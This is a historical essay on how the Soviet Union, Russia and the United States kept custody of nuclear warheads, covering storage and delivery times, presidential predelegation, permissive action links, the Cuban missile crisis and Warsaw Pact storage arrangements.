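More than two thirds of the delivery time is spent on the road, so the total depends mainly on the assumed speed. Delivery takes 21½ hours at 40 kilometres an hour and more than 42 hours at 15. If the warheads are only 10 kilometres away, it takes about 9½ hours. Storing the warheads closer would save more time than faster paperwork or mating could, which is presumably why so many of them were at or near the bases.

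The warheads may be most vulnerable before they leave the store, even though another step takes longer. The store is large and fixed, and until the trucks leave, a single strike could destroy everything in it or block the way out. A moving convoy is hard to find, and with eleven convoys on different roads, the loss of one would remove only a fraction of the warheads. An attacker would therefore do best to hit the store in the first three and a half hours after the order, or before the order came.

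The slowness also gave the leadership 29 hours in which it could call the warheads back, which is impossible once a missile is in flight. But recalling a convoy requires a way to reach it, and with four radio vehicles for up to eleven convoys, most would have had none of their own. The shortage that Uranium-6 revealed was therefore a problem for negative control as much as for speed.

### Russian storage today

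Russia still keeps its non-strategic warheads apart from their delivery systems. Podvig and Serrat count twelve national-level stores and 34 smaller base-level facilities, many of them attached to particular air or missile bases. Each base-level facility would receive its warheads from a national-level store, in some cases several hundred kilometres away.

Custody is now more central in one respect than it was in the late Soviet period, when the services ran most of the base-level units themselves. Since 2009 all of these units have answered to the Twelfth Main Directorate. In 2007 its head said that the only deployed nuclear weapons were those on land-based intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Russian officials have repeatedly said since then that all the non-strategic warheads are in central storage. Outsiders cannot check this, because no treaty has given inspectors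 access to the warheads or the stores.

Moscow's missile defences are a possible exception. In 2012, Sutyagin attributed 68 warheads to their interceptors, arguing that the interceptors were too inaccurate to work without nuclear explosions. An interceptor has minutes to act, so if it needs a nuclear warhead, that warhead can hardly be stored far away.

In what Russian planners call a "threatening period", the directorate could move warheads from a national-level store to a base-level one and hold them there. Podvig and Serrat think this would suit a situation short of open crisis, partly as a signal to the other side. Russia reportedly practised such a transfer in February 2013. In a real emergency, the directorate's mobile units could take warheads straight to the troops and mate them in the field, though they could not keep this up for long. The choice is much like the one the R-12 regiments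 had, between accepting part of the delay early, at the risk of alarming an opponent, and facing all of it later.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* estimates Russia's total stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, slightly more than a year earlier. It finds that the large growth in non-strategic weapons the Pentagon predicted five years ago has not happened.

Belarus is the hardest case to judge. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia and Belarus have announced a nuclear-sharing arrangement, and Belarusian units now operate the Iskander-M, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Satellite pictures show what looks like a warhead store at Asipovichy. By May 2025, according to Army Recognition, an ammunition base there had triple fencing, a covered entrance for inspecting vehicles and a platform for unloading warheads from trains.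 The *Bulletin* describes a storage site in Belarus as apparently nearing completion.

The existence of a storage site does not prove that it holds warheads. Western officials reportedly confirmed that Russian nuclear weapons had arrived in Belarus, but FAS noted in *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* that it was unclear whether they meant the warheads or only the launchers. According to Army Recognition, warheads would probably come by rail from central storage in Russia rather than being kept at Asipovichy in peacetime.

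In May 2026 Russian and Belarusian forces rehearsed delivering nuclear warheads to missile units. The Russian defence ministry said it had brought warheads to temporary storage sites in a Belarusian missile brigade's deployment area, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Claims Nuclear Warheads for Iskander-M Delivered to Belarus* (2026). The missile crews practised receiving the warheads, loading them onto missiles and moving secretly to their positions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes the same events as mock deliveries. In June a senior NATO official said the alliance saw no sign of Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus, but that the infrastructure there would let Russia bring them in quickly, according to the Ukrainian news site ForUA.

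The official's statement does not rule out that Russia brought in real warheads for a few days and then took them home. Russia much more likely used training models, which would serve the exercise just as well without putting live weapons on the road. Pictures of the loading cannot show which were used. Soviet anti-aircraft units had dummy nuclear missiles with a small radioactive capsule inside, so that they would pass as real even when checked with a radiation detector.

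## American practice: weapons kept with the forces and on alert

The United States started with something close to central custody, because the armed forces could get a weapon from the Atomic Energy Commission only if the president ordered a transfer. In April 1947 President Truman learned that the stockpile held only about 13 weapons, that none were assembled, and that no competent assembly teams were available.

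The services wanted custody from the beginning. As the Department of Defense recounts, General Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked them with the commission, argued in November 1947 that they could not be ready at all times without custody. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, thought the weapons would be of no use to people who had no experience of handling, storing or maintaining them. The generals replied the next spring that men who would use a weapon in battle must first have handled, assembled and repaired it. The services lacked this experience because they did not have the weapons, so they could not meet Lilienthal's objection without first getting custody.

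Truman turned them down in July 1948 and the bombs stayed in America, although the Soviet blockade of Berlin had begun a month earlier and he had already ordered B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany. The technical objection soon weakened, because the commission did not have enough staff to look after the stockpile by itself. At one permanent store it had only 11 people, and about 500 military personnel did the inspection and maintenance. The Soviet stores worked in much the same way while industry ran them.

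The Korean War changed Truman's mind, but only partly at first. Bombs of that period had a removable capsule of nuclear material, without which they could not produce a nuclear explosion. Truman could therefore send the bombs abroad and keep the capsules at home.

| Date | Presidential decision | What the military then held |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | Truman sends bombs without capsules to Britain, then to Guam and an aircraft carrier | Incomplete weapons |
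| April 1951 | Truman releases some capsules, which reach Guam in June | A few complete bombs |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower allows capsules to match the incomplete bombs on ships and at bases where no foreign government has a say | Complete bombs at several places overseas |
| December 1954 | Eisenhower approves storage at operational bases in the United States | A growing share of the stockpile |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower leaves weapons above 600 kilotons with the commission, even at military bases | Lower-yield weapons |
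| February 1959 | Eisenhower hands over the high-yield weapons at those bases too | About 82 per cent of the stockpile |
| February 1967 | Johnson hands over the rest | Everything |

According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the American stockpile grew from about 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953 to some 18,000 weapons when he left in 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen of the bombs in 1953, but by 1961 the military controlled 90 per cent of the stockpile.

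Shared custody worked worst between 1955 and 1959. The commission had to post custodians at air bases for bombs above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody could put a capsule in these bombs unless a custodian approved and was present. Crews had to install the capsule before they loaded the bomb, so an aircraft that fled a threatened base with an incomplete bomb would have had to land again before it could attack. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, also complained that a civilian custodian aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what the ship carried. The commission gave way by appointing the ships' captains, and then the base commanders, as its custodians, which meant that the officer who wanted a bomb loaded could give the required consent himself.

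An exercise in June 1955 had shown that transferring the commission's remaining weapons in an emergency might involve serious delays. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved an automatic procedure under which the custodians would release all of these weapons, without a further decision by the president, if one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency. A revision in 1960 gave this power to the Joint Chiefs of Staff instead and required a written certificate with a code word. An American custodian would then have asked for much the same thing as the Soviet officer who refused General Kulikov his four warheads, but by 1960 the rule covered only a small part of the American stockpile.

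By 1966 the commission itself saw no practical purpose in keeping custody of its last 1,800 weapons, about 6 per cent of the total. The weapons were already in military depots, and giving up custody would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year.

Presidents kept some control over nuclear weapons after handing them to the armed forces. In *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver classes decisions about where to deploy a weapon and how alert to keep it as operational, and presidents remained involved in at least the first. Eisenhower personally signed each authorisation to disperse weapons, with the numbers on separate papers for secrecy. Kennedy rejected the plan for the 1962 fiscal year and held the forces roughly to the previous year's limits, and Johnson set a ceiling for Europe. These controls determined how many weapons a command had, but could not stop a unit from using them.

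### Dispersal at home and among allies

The Joint Chiefs gave their reasons for dispersal in 1955. Commanders planned to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war, when resupply would be difficult, so they needed those weapons at hand from the start. Spreading the weapons out would also make the stockpile harder to destroy. The schedule for 1955 to 1957 sent weapons to 22 air force bases in the United States, with ten naval bases, 21 anti-aircraft missile sites and 35 fighter bases to follow.

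The services wanted even more weapons. General Gavin told Congress that the army alone required 151,000, and that a field army might use 423 in one day of intense combat. The army never got close to 151,000, but by May 1965 the United States had more than 5,900 warheads in Western Europe, including 2,400 for tactical missiles, 1,240 bombs and 975 artillery shells.

The law kept some weapons in the United States separate from their users. State National Guard units made up more than half of the country's active air defence units, but guardsmen could not have custody of nuclear warheads because they were not Defense Department employees. A federal detachment at each site therefore controlled the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate. This arrangement was still a problem in January 1969.

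The same difficulty arose on a larger scale with allied forces, since American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. The department took custody to mean that nobody could gain access to a weapon without authorisation except by force. This was easy to arrange for howitzers and short-range missiles. The warheads stayed in an American store until an American commander allowed troops to mate them in a crisis, and even then the American custodian kept the capsule or arming plug until an authenticated order came. With the longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles, removing a part would have taken too much time, so a launch instead required two keys, one held by an American officer and the other by an allied officer.

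Such arrangements were harder to apply to fighter-bombers. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, an American general, decided to put allied strike aircraft on alert with complete American weapons aboard. The procedures took effect in July, with two aircraft in each approved squadron at 15 minutes' readiness. When members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases later that year, they found that a teenage sentry with a carbine was in effect the only American control over one armed German aircraft. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist travelling with them, asked the sentry how he would stop a pilot who suddenly decided to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

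The Defense Department argued that this was custody, because no allied aircraft could fly with the weapons until the proper authority released them. Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, was willing to accept a guard beside a parked aircraft as custody of a sort, but not "after the wheels are up". In its early 1961 report, the committee accused the department of ignoring the intent of the law and telling Congress too late, and recommended a PAL on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

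### Minutes of warning

Strategic Air Command did the same with its bombers on a much larger scale. By 1960 about a third of them were on ground alert, with bombs loaded and crews living close to the runway, so that they could take off within about 15 minutes, roughly the warning that radar could give of a missile attack. A Soviet R-12 regiment at its lowest readiness needed hours to launch. Kennedy raised the share of bombers on alert to half in 1961.

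For much of the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept around a dozen nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at any time, where an attack on their bases could not destroy them. It ended the practice in 1968 after crashes in Spain and Greenland. The crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an authenticated order to continue. This control depended on discipline and on the need for several men to cooperate.

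Missiles again shortened the time needed to launch. The early liquid-fuelled Atlas took about 15 minutes to prepare. The solid-fuelled Minuteman, which entered service during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, could leave its silo within about a minute of the crew's launch command. The Minuteman force grew to 1,000 missiles with their warheads fitted.

Polaris submarines began patrols in November 1960, each carrying 16 nuclear missiles. They were the best answer to a surprise attack because an enemy could not easily find them, so their crews did not need to fire within minutes. The crews also had complete physical possession of the weapons, as Soviet submarine crews did.

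Silos could not be hidden, which made it tempting to launch on warning, meaning to fire on sensor reports of an attack before any enemy warhead has exploded. According to the National Security Archive, the army officer William Odom objected that the explosions from such a strike could destroy American missiles arriving in a later one. He advised cancelling the option, but it stayed in the war plan. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush worried that keeping so many weapons on high alert might lead to an accidental or unauthorised launch.

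### The argument for readiness

The generals' fear of surprise attack was reasonable. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a set of secret American studies. According to Bruce Blair (2014), a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher on nuclear command, all of them concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. With fifteen minutes' warning, bombs stored in separate depots would have been of little use.

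The military also thought that divided responsibility was dangerous in itself. In their 1948 memorandum on custody, the services warned that when two authorities control a single function, people may fail to act because they are confused about who must do what. An acting defence secretary repeated the point in the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, which called for the transfer of all completed weapons. The department reasoned that an atomic weapon, like any other, was part of a weapons system, and that whoever was responsible for the rest of the system should also have the weapon.

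Commitments to allies were another reason. NATO had failed to raise the conventional forces its plans called for, and in 1954 the United States decided to make up the difference with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs thought that storing them in Europe would assure allied populations that their forces could counter Soviet aggression. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, was still trying to reassure allies this way. He told NATO defence ministers, who suspected the United States of backing away from its commitments, how many nuclear weapons it had in Europe. Weapons kept in the United States would have reassured the ministers less, however quickly aircraft could deliver them.

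This argument is much stronger for bombers and silo missiles than for thousands of shells and short-range missiles near the front. According to an October 1964 paper giving McNamara's own views, Europe already held more weapons than the forces there could use. An advancing army could also have captured many of them. The Joint Chiefs had considered that risk in the early 1950s and judged it no greater than the risk to the American troops already there. They seem to have overlooked the difference between losing a battalion and losing a nuclear weapon.

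### Authority in advance

Weapons on 15 minutes' alert were of little use if everyone who could order their use had been killed. Eisenhower first authorised the use of nuclear weapons in advance in 1956, for the air defence of the United States. The broader authorisation of May 1957 was only a guideline, and officials took more than two years to turn it into instructions for commanders.

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the situations the instructions covered, including a nuclear attack on the United States, a missile launch against it from a submarine, and a major assault, nuclear or not, on large American forces abroad. If the Warsaw Pact had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, and the president had been out of reach, the American commander in Europe could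 have used nuclear weapons first. The authority lasted only until he could contact the president or a successor.

A September 1964 memorandum to President Johnson from McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, sets out when commanders could use nuclear weapons without consultation. According to the National Security Archive's summary, they could do so only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or a submarine about to fire. In other cases they had to make every effort to reach the president, as far as the survival of their command allowed. If Soviet strategic forces had struck the United States and the president could not be found, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory. If the attack had hit only American forces overseas, their commanders could strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet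 Union.

That last rule might have kept a war in Germany from becoming a general one, but only if Soviet leaders had shown the same restraint, and they did not know the rule existed. Burr also notes that the first American war plans assumed a massive nuclear strike at the outset, which is hard to reconcile with any wish to limit the fighting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* is still censored where it covers what the commander should do if a nuclear attack has occurred and he cannot reach the Joint Chiefs.

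Eisenhower was uneasy about the arrangement. In June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for speed might require greater delegation. He repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions and did not want commanders to pass the authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Germany, without his specific approval. Only six or seven officers were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would hear of them anyway and try to restrict or expel American forces. The secret held until the early 1980s. Johnson helped keep it during the 1964 election campaign by denying that commanders had any such authority, six months after he had renewed it.

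Careful wording mattered because the commanders' forces already had the weapons, and in the late 1950s most of the weapons had no coded lock.

### Locks for weapons already in the field

On the committee's recommendation, Kennedy ordered the Atomic Energy Commission in April 1962 to develop and produce PALs for weapons that supported allied forces. In June he extended the requirement to the weapons of American forces under NATO commands in Europe. Officials worried mainly that an ally might seize or use the weapons, though some also worried about American officers. The services resisted for a long time. They eventually accepted the locks partly because they could then disperse weapons in a crisis, out of reach of a Soviet strike, without losing control over their use.

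The earliest devices were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Some blocked the space where a firing component had to go, and others interrupted a circuit or covered the arming controls. The next device was an electromechanical switch inside the weapon, which a crew unlocked by plugging in a portable unit and entering a four-digit code. A version for bombs let the crew of a suitable aircraft do this from the cockpit. Later models took six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers also placed the device deep inside the weapon, because a thief could more easily wire around a lock than guess the code.

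PALs were installed slowly. In June 1965 Johnson was still asking for them in Europe "at the earliest practicable date", starting with the weapons on alert. In 1968 the government was extending them to some weapons in the Pacific. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other (almost certainly Greece and Turkey, over Cyprus), the defence secretary learned that many of the tactical weapons in the region had no PAL and that some local commanders wanted them. Installation took about two more years to complete. Even in 1981, roughly half of the American weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks.

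Bombers and land-based strategic missiles used a different device, the coded switch, which blocks the release of a bomb or the launch of a missile but does not lock the warhead itself. The air force had these switches working by about 1977. Some bombers had both PALs and coded switches. Ground crews unlocked the PALs before take-off, but the aircraft could not release its weapons until it received a further code.

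The navy went without coded locks for much longer. No foreigners had custody of its weapons, capture at sea was unlikely, and messages to a submerged submarine might not get through. It relied instead on launch procedures that required several keys held by different people, an announcement to the whole boat and the work of much of the crew. These protected fairly well against one mad captain but poorly against a crew that believed a false order. A lock that needed a code from shore would have stopped such a crew from launching, but it might also have stopped the submarine from firing after an attack on Washington. Missile submarines got a comparable coded control only in the 1990s.

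### Eight zeros

According to Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, the air force had set the codes for the locks on Minuteman missiles to 00000000, and the code was so widely known that the locks gave little protection. McNamara told Blair that in the 1960s he had thought the locks were working.

According to Blair (2015), before 1977 the missiles would not accept the launch command unless a panel in each underground launch control centre showed eight zeros before the crew turned their keys. The crews knew the number. Blair supports this with a 1973 Minuteman manual.

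After press reports in 2013 that the Minuteman launch code had been 00000000, the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon flatly denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. In a longer excerpt from the reply, quoted by Commonplace Facts (2020), the Pentagon said that a launch takes two separate processes. Somebody must first unlock the missile, and two launch control centres must then command it to fire, using codes that the centres do not store. Blair called the reply misleading at best.

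The description of the two processes is in the present tense, so it may be accurate and still not apply to the years before 1977. The denial is harder to reconcile with Blair's account. Perhaps the air force does not count a setting that every crew knew, and nobody changed, as a code, but this is a guess. Blair served in those control centres in the early 1970s and can point to the manual, so he is probably right about what the panel showed. If so, for about fifteen years the launch crews of the largest American missile force needed no secret information from above to unlock their missiles. The rule that more than one crew had to take part, and the crews' own obedience, kept them from launching without an order.

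## Soviet warheads abroad: Cuba in 1962 and Eastern Europe afterwards

In 1962 the United States had about 4,375 nuclear weapons in Europe, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012). That summer Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev secretly began sending nuclear weapons to Cuba, less than 200 kilometres from Florida. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home on 28 October. During those weeks the Soviet Union had to maintain central custody of its warheads more than 9,000 kilometres from Moscow, on an island that the Americans seemed about to invade.

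Custodians travelled with the warheads. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who ran a central store of the same "S" class as the 332nd facility, took charge of the arsenal on Cuba. According to his memoir, *The War was Averted*, he took orders directly from the head of the Twelfth Main Directorate. Before the first ship, the *Indigirka*, sailed in September, naval specialists hid explosive charges in its hull. If an enemy tried to capture the ship, Beloborodov and the captain were to decide together whether to sink it, and Beloborodov kept the key to the room with the controls. The two men could therefore have destroyed the 90 warheads on board without asking Moscow, although they could not have fired any of them.

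The counts in the table come from the National Security Archive (2013). Most of the yields and locations come from research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, published by the National Security Archive (2008).

| Weapon | Warheads | Yield of each | Where the warheads were |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missile | 36 | 1 megaton | Underground store at Bejucal, south of Havana |
| R-14, a longer-range missile | 24 | 1 megaton | Aboard the *Aleksandrovsk*, never unloaded |
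| FKR-1 cruise missile, range 180 km | 80 | 14 kilotons | Around Santiago de Cuba in the east, and probably near Mariel in the west |
| Luna short-range rocket | 12 | 2 kilotons | Underground store near Managua, 8 km from Bejucal |
| Bomb for the Il-28 light bomber | 6 | 12 kilotons | A seaside property that the former dictator Batista had used |

The *Aleksandrovsk* arrived on 23 or 25 October (accounts differ) with the R-14 warheads and 44 of the cruise missile warheads. Soviet crews unloaded these 44 on the nights of 26 to 28 October, the most dangerous days of the crisis, because Moscow still meant to leave its tactical weapons in Cuba.

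The distance between warhead and launcher varied greatly. The R-12 warheads at Bejucal were about 70 kilometres in a straight line from the missile sites around San Cristóbal, and about 240 from those around Sagua la Grande. Norris puts these warheads in vans beside the missile sites, but the vans that American aircraft photographed were at Bejucal. The cruise missile warheads in the east were in the same part of the island as the regiment that would fire them, and within range of the American naval base at Guantánamo.

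Beloborodov writes that Soviet and Cuban forces heavily guarded the warheads. At Bejucal the guard was discreet enough to mislead the CIA. On 16 October the agency told Kennedy that Bejucal was the "best candidate" for a warhead store. Its analysts then noticed that the site had only one fence, and by 22 October they had turned to another site with double fences and guard tents. The single fence helped protect the warheads from an air strike, but it would have been less useful against anyone who already knew they were there.

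The warheads also had to stay below 20°C, but because of the climate, the temperature in uncooled bunkers never fell below 25°C. Beloborodov's men kept the warheads cool enough with household air conditioners and ice from the Cuban food trade.

### What General Pliev was allowed to do

General Issa Pliev, an old friend of both Khrushchev and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, commanded the roughly 43,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. Two documents dated 8 September 1962 deal with his authority. Malinovsky and the Chief of the General Staff, Zakharov, signed only one of them, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962). It left the decision to use Soviet forces in combat to the Soviet government. The R-12 and R-14 missiles were to fire only on a signal from Moscow, and the cruise missiles were to strike Guantánamo only on a signal from the General Staff.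 Pliev could bring the air defences into action himself. The order has no separate rule for the Luna warheads.

The second document would have filled that gap. The draft, whose Russian text is in the National Security Archive, would have let Pliev decide personally to use the Luna rockets, the Il-28 bombs and the cruise missiles, but only if American forces were landing, the fight to destroy them was dragging on and he could not get instructions from the defence minister. These terms were close to those Eisenhower had approved for American commanders. Malinovsky never signed the draft, but General Ivanov initialled it and an air force general named Davidkov read it on 10 September.

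It is less clear whether Pliev had the same authority by word of mouth. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders this permission orally before they left Moscow, and other Soviet veterans agree. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, holds that Pliev never had it during the crisis. Norris writes that Moscow gave it but withdrew it after Kennedy's speech of 22 October. Gribkov's testimony is shaky, because he claimed in early 1994 that Pliev had ordered warheads out of storage without permission, then told Kramer that September that he could not be certain. According to Kramer, Pliev asked Moscow on 26 October for authority to prepare tactical missiles for launch, which he probably would not have done if he thought he already had it. But the request also fits Norris's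 account, since Moscow would have withdrawn the authority by then.

The cables from Moscow are clearer, although historians have sometimes misdated them. Malinovsky signed them "Director" and used the code names Trostnik ("reed") for himself and Pavlov for Pliev. In the first *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), sent late on 22 October, he ordered Pliev to prepare to repel a landing using all Soviet and Cuban forces except the medium-range missiles and "all Beloborodov's cargo", which meant the warheads.

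Kramer dates a second ban to 25 October, but in the published cable of that date Malinovsky instead told Pliev to keep the R-14 warheads on the *Aleksandrovsk* and get the ship ready to go home. Kramer relies on a November 1992 article in the Russian army's newspaper, which may describe another cable that is still closed. The explicit ban is from 27 October, when Malinovsky wrote "We categorically confirm" that Pliev was not to use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow. The word "confirm" suggests that Malinovsky thought he had already forbidden this but wasn't sure Pliev had understood.

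Kramer reads this last cable as the answer to Pliev's request of 26 October, whose text is not available. Pliev apparently also reported that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, without issuing them to the crews, and asked Moscow to approve. Moscow refused, but some warheads may already have been on the road. Soviet veterans told Dobbs that a consignment left Bejucal for the R-12 sites around Sagua la Grande and arrived at about noon on 27 October. Beloborodov told Kramer in 1994 that no warhead of any type had left storage during the crisis, but his memoir mentions "partial measures" after 22 October to move warheads closer to very remote units. He may have meant in 1994 only that nobody had issued warheads to the missile crews.

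Some warheads were therefore probably moved. If Dobbs's veterans are right, Pliev's most powerful weapons could now be prepared without a long road journey, although the custodians still held the warheads. Central custody denied him the right to release a warhead, but in that case it did not stop him from having warheads moved closer to their launchers. Glaeser, a sociologist, argues that moving military units from peacetime routine to crisis deployment quickly caused both leaders serious command problems, while each believed that the other side was still in control.

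### Barriers on the island

Kramer finds no technical safeguard on the nuclear weapons in Cuba that would have stopped an unauthorised launch. The National Security Archive agrees about the tactical weapons, which their units could physically fire, but says that commanders needed codes from Moscow to use the R-12 and R-14 missiles.

These two accounts probably conflict less than they seem to. Soviet strategic missiles had no electronic blocking yet, so the codes most likely only proved that an order was genuine. Beloborodov's 1992 statement supports this. He said the missile officers needed an order from the General Staff through their own chain of command, and the warhead officers needed their own special codes. An officer who wanted to fire without Moscow's approval would have needed the cooperation of both groups.

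He would also have needed time to launch the R-12s, because the signed order of 8 September put the missile regiments at the lowest level of readiness, from which a launch took many hours. It is unclear how many of the missiles could have fired at all. General Statsenko, who commanded them, reported in December 1962 that all 24 launchers had been ready on 27 October, but Norris cites him as saying that six to eight missiles were operational the next day.

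The barrier was much weaker for the tactical weapons, and Beloborodov's staff had been practising to make final preparation faster. For secrecy, they had also agreed with Pliev's headquarters to give all orders orally, so an improper order to move a warhead would have left no document to check.

Even the custodians had reasons to want the weapons used. Beloborodov was the officer whose refusal was supposed to keep the warheads in their stores. One night on the shore near Mariel, he and some fellow officers watched American aircraft and warships and agreed that they would fight beside the Cubans if war broke out. He put the odds in conventional arms at ten to one and thought that only tactical nuclear weapons could repel a massive assault. He believed that using them would in principle be lawful, and also that it would be "the beginning of the end".

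The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviet forces would almost certainly have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo if the Americans had landed. That seems too strong, because Moscow had just forbidden it and, according to Beloborodov, the link with Moscow was permanent and reliable. But American air strikes might well have cut that link, leaving the decision to Pliev and Beloborodov. The Americans did not know that the tactical warheads were there.

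### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet Foxtrot-class diesel submarines were also heading for Cuba, each carrying one torpedo with a nuclear warhead, according to the National Security Archive. The torpedoes were aboard from the start of the voyage, so no one ashore had to release them to the captains. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once. The American forces hunting the submarines were unaware of the danger.

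The worst moment came on 27 October aboard the submarine B-59, commanded by Valentin Savitsky. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also aboard. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an officer on the boat, and appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov recalled that while American ships were harassing the submerged boat, Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now" and die rather than disgrace the navy. By Orlov's account, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov also said that Savitsky had ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo, a claim that the National Security Archive (2012) calls controversial.

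Arkhipov gave his own account at a conference in Moscow in 1997. History News Network quotes him as saying that American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 cannon shells, and that a searchlight blinded the men on the bridge. Since men were on the bridge, the boat had already surfaced, so Arkhipov is describing a different moment from Orlov, who places the captain's outburst before they came up. The National Security Archive reads Arkhipov's talk as implicitly confirming that Savitsky could have used the torpedo that night.

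The evidence supports the view that the captain, Savitsky, was frightened and exhausted, had a nuclear weapon within reach, could not contact any superior who might restrain him except the one on board, and may have threatened to fire. There is weaker evidence for the popular story that Arkhipov saved the world by refusing his consent. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and then consulted two other officers, and nobody vetoed a launch order. Arkhipov's presence may still have mattered a great deal, but he was on board because of his post in the brigade, and the other three boats presumably had to manage without him.

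### Castro as a nuclear ally

Kramer argues that the crisis strengthened Moscow's refusal to share control of nuclear weapons with its Warsaw Pact allies in Eastern Europe. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev had considered putting the Luna rockets and Il-28 bombers in Cuba under Fidel Castro's command, but he decided against it. On 26 October Castro urged him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded, which Khrushchev had no intention of doing. The next day Soviet air defence crews shot down an American U-2, although their rules allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft, and Khrushchev wrongly believed that Castro had given the order. In Kramer's view, these events and Pliev's request for more freedom convinced the Soviet leaders that they needed strict procedures and technical locks, above all for weapons abroad.

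Documents that have appeared since suggest it took them a few weeks longer. Around 5 November, Malinovsky told Pliev that the tactical warheads should stay in Cuba under his command. On 8 November Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy in Havana, proposed gradually handing all the remaining Soviet weapons over to the Cubans, and Moscow approved the next day. The text of his proposal quoted by the National Security Archive does not mention the warheads. But on 13 November he promised Castro the weapons and added that inspectors would find the warheads practically impossible to locate. Norris believes that the Cubans would at first have operated the launchers while Soviet troops kept the warheads, much as the Americans did with their NATO allies, and that the Cubans would have received the warheads later.

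Castro then ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. By 22 November Mikoyan wanted the warheads out. Castro begged him to leave them and suggested hiding them in caves. Mikoyan replied that an "unpublished law", which he had most likely invented, forbade the Soviet Union to transfer nuclear weapons to other countries. The last warheads left on 1 December. Soviet leaders had evidently still considered sharing weapons with Castro after his message of 26 October, and gave up the idea only after nearly another month of dealing with him.

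### Launchers without warheads

The Warsaw Pact allies had no part in the Cuban deployment, and Moscow did not tell them about the missiles beforehand. By 1962 their armies were already receiving Soviet aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but Soviet troops kept every warhead. In a war, the allied launchers would have passed to direct Soviet command before anyone fitted warheads to them, so the allies would not have had a second key like the one some NATO forces held.

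Secret agreements determined where the warheads would be kept. The agreements with East Germany covered about 16 storage sites, all controlled by special troops of the Soviet forces there. Czechoslovakia, which had no Soviet garrison, agreed in 1961 and 1962 that the Soviet Union could send in warheads in an emergency. A treaty signed in December 1965 provided for permanent storage at three sites in western Czechoslovakia. Hungary had signed a similar agreement shortly before, and Poland signed one in early 1967. A senior East European officer later said that "no one from our side had permission to enter" the stores, and that most Soviet officials could not enter either.

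After the Cuban crisis, Moscow moved more warheads onto allied territory, closer to where they would be used, and relied on the custodians to keep them under central control.

Some of the allies objected. Soviet planners had begun to think that a nuclear war might be confined to Europe, and East European leaders feared that it would be fought on their land without their consent. At a Pact meeting in January 1965, Romania and Czechoslovakia asked for a direct say in the use of nuclear weapons on East European soil. Romania repeated the request in February 1966, and in July Czechoslovakia and Hungary joined it in asking for more say in the alliance. Moscow refused each time, and in the Pact's exercises only the Soviet command authorised the simulated nuclear strikes.

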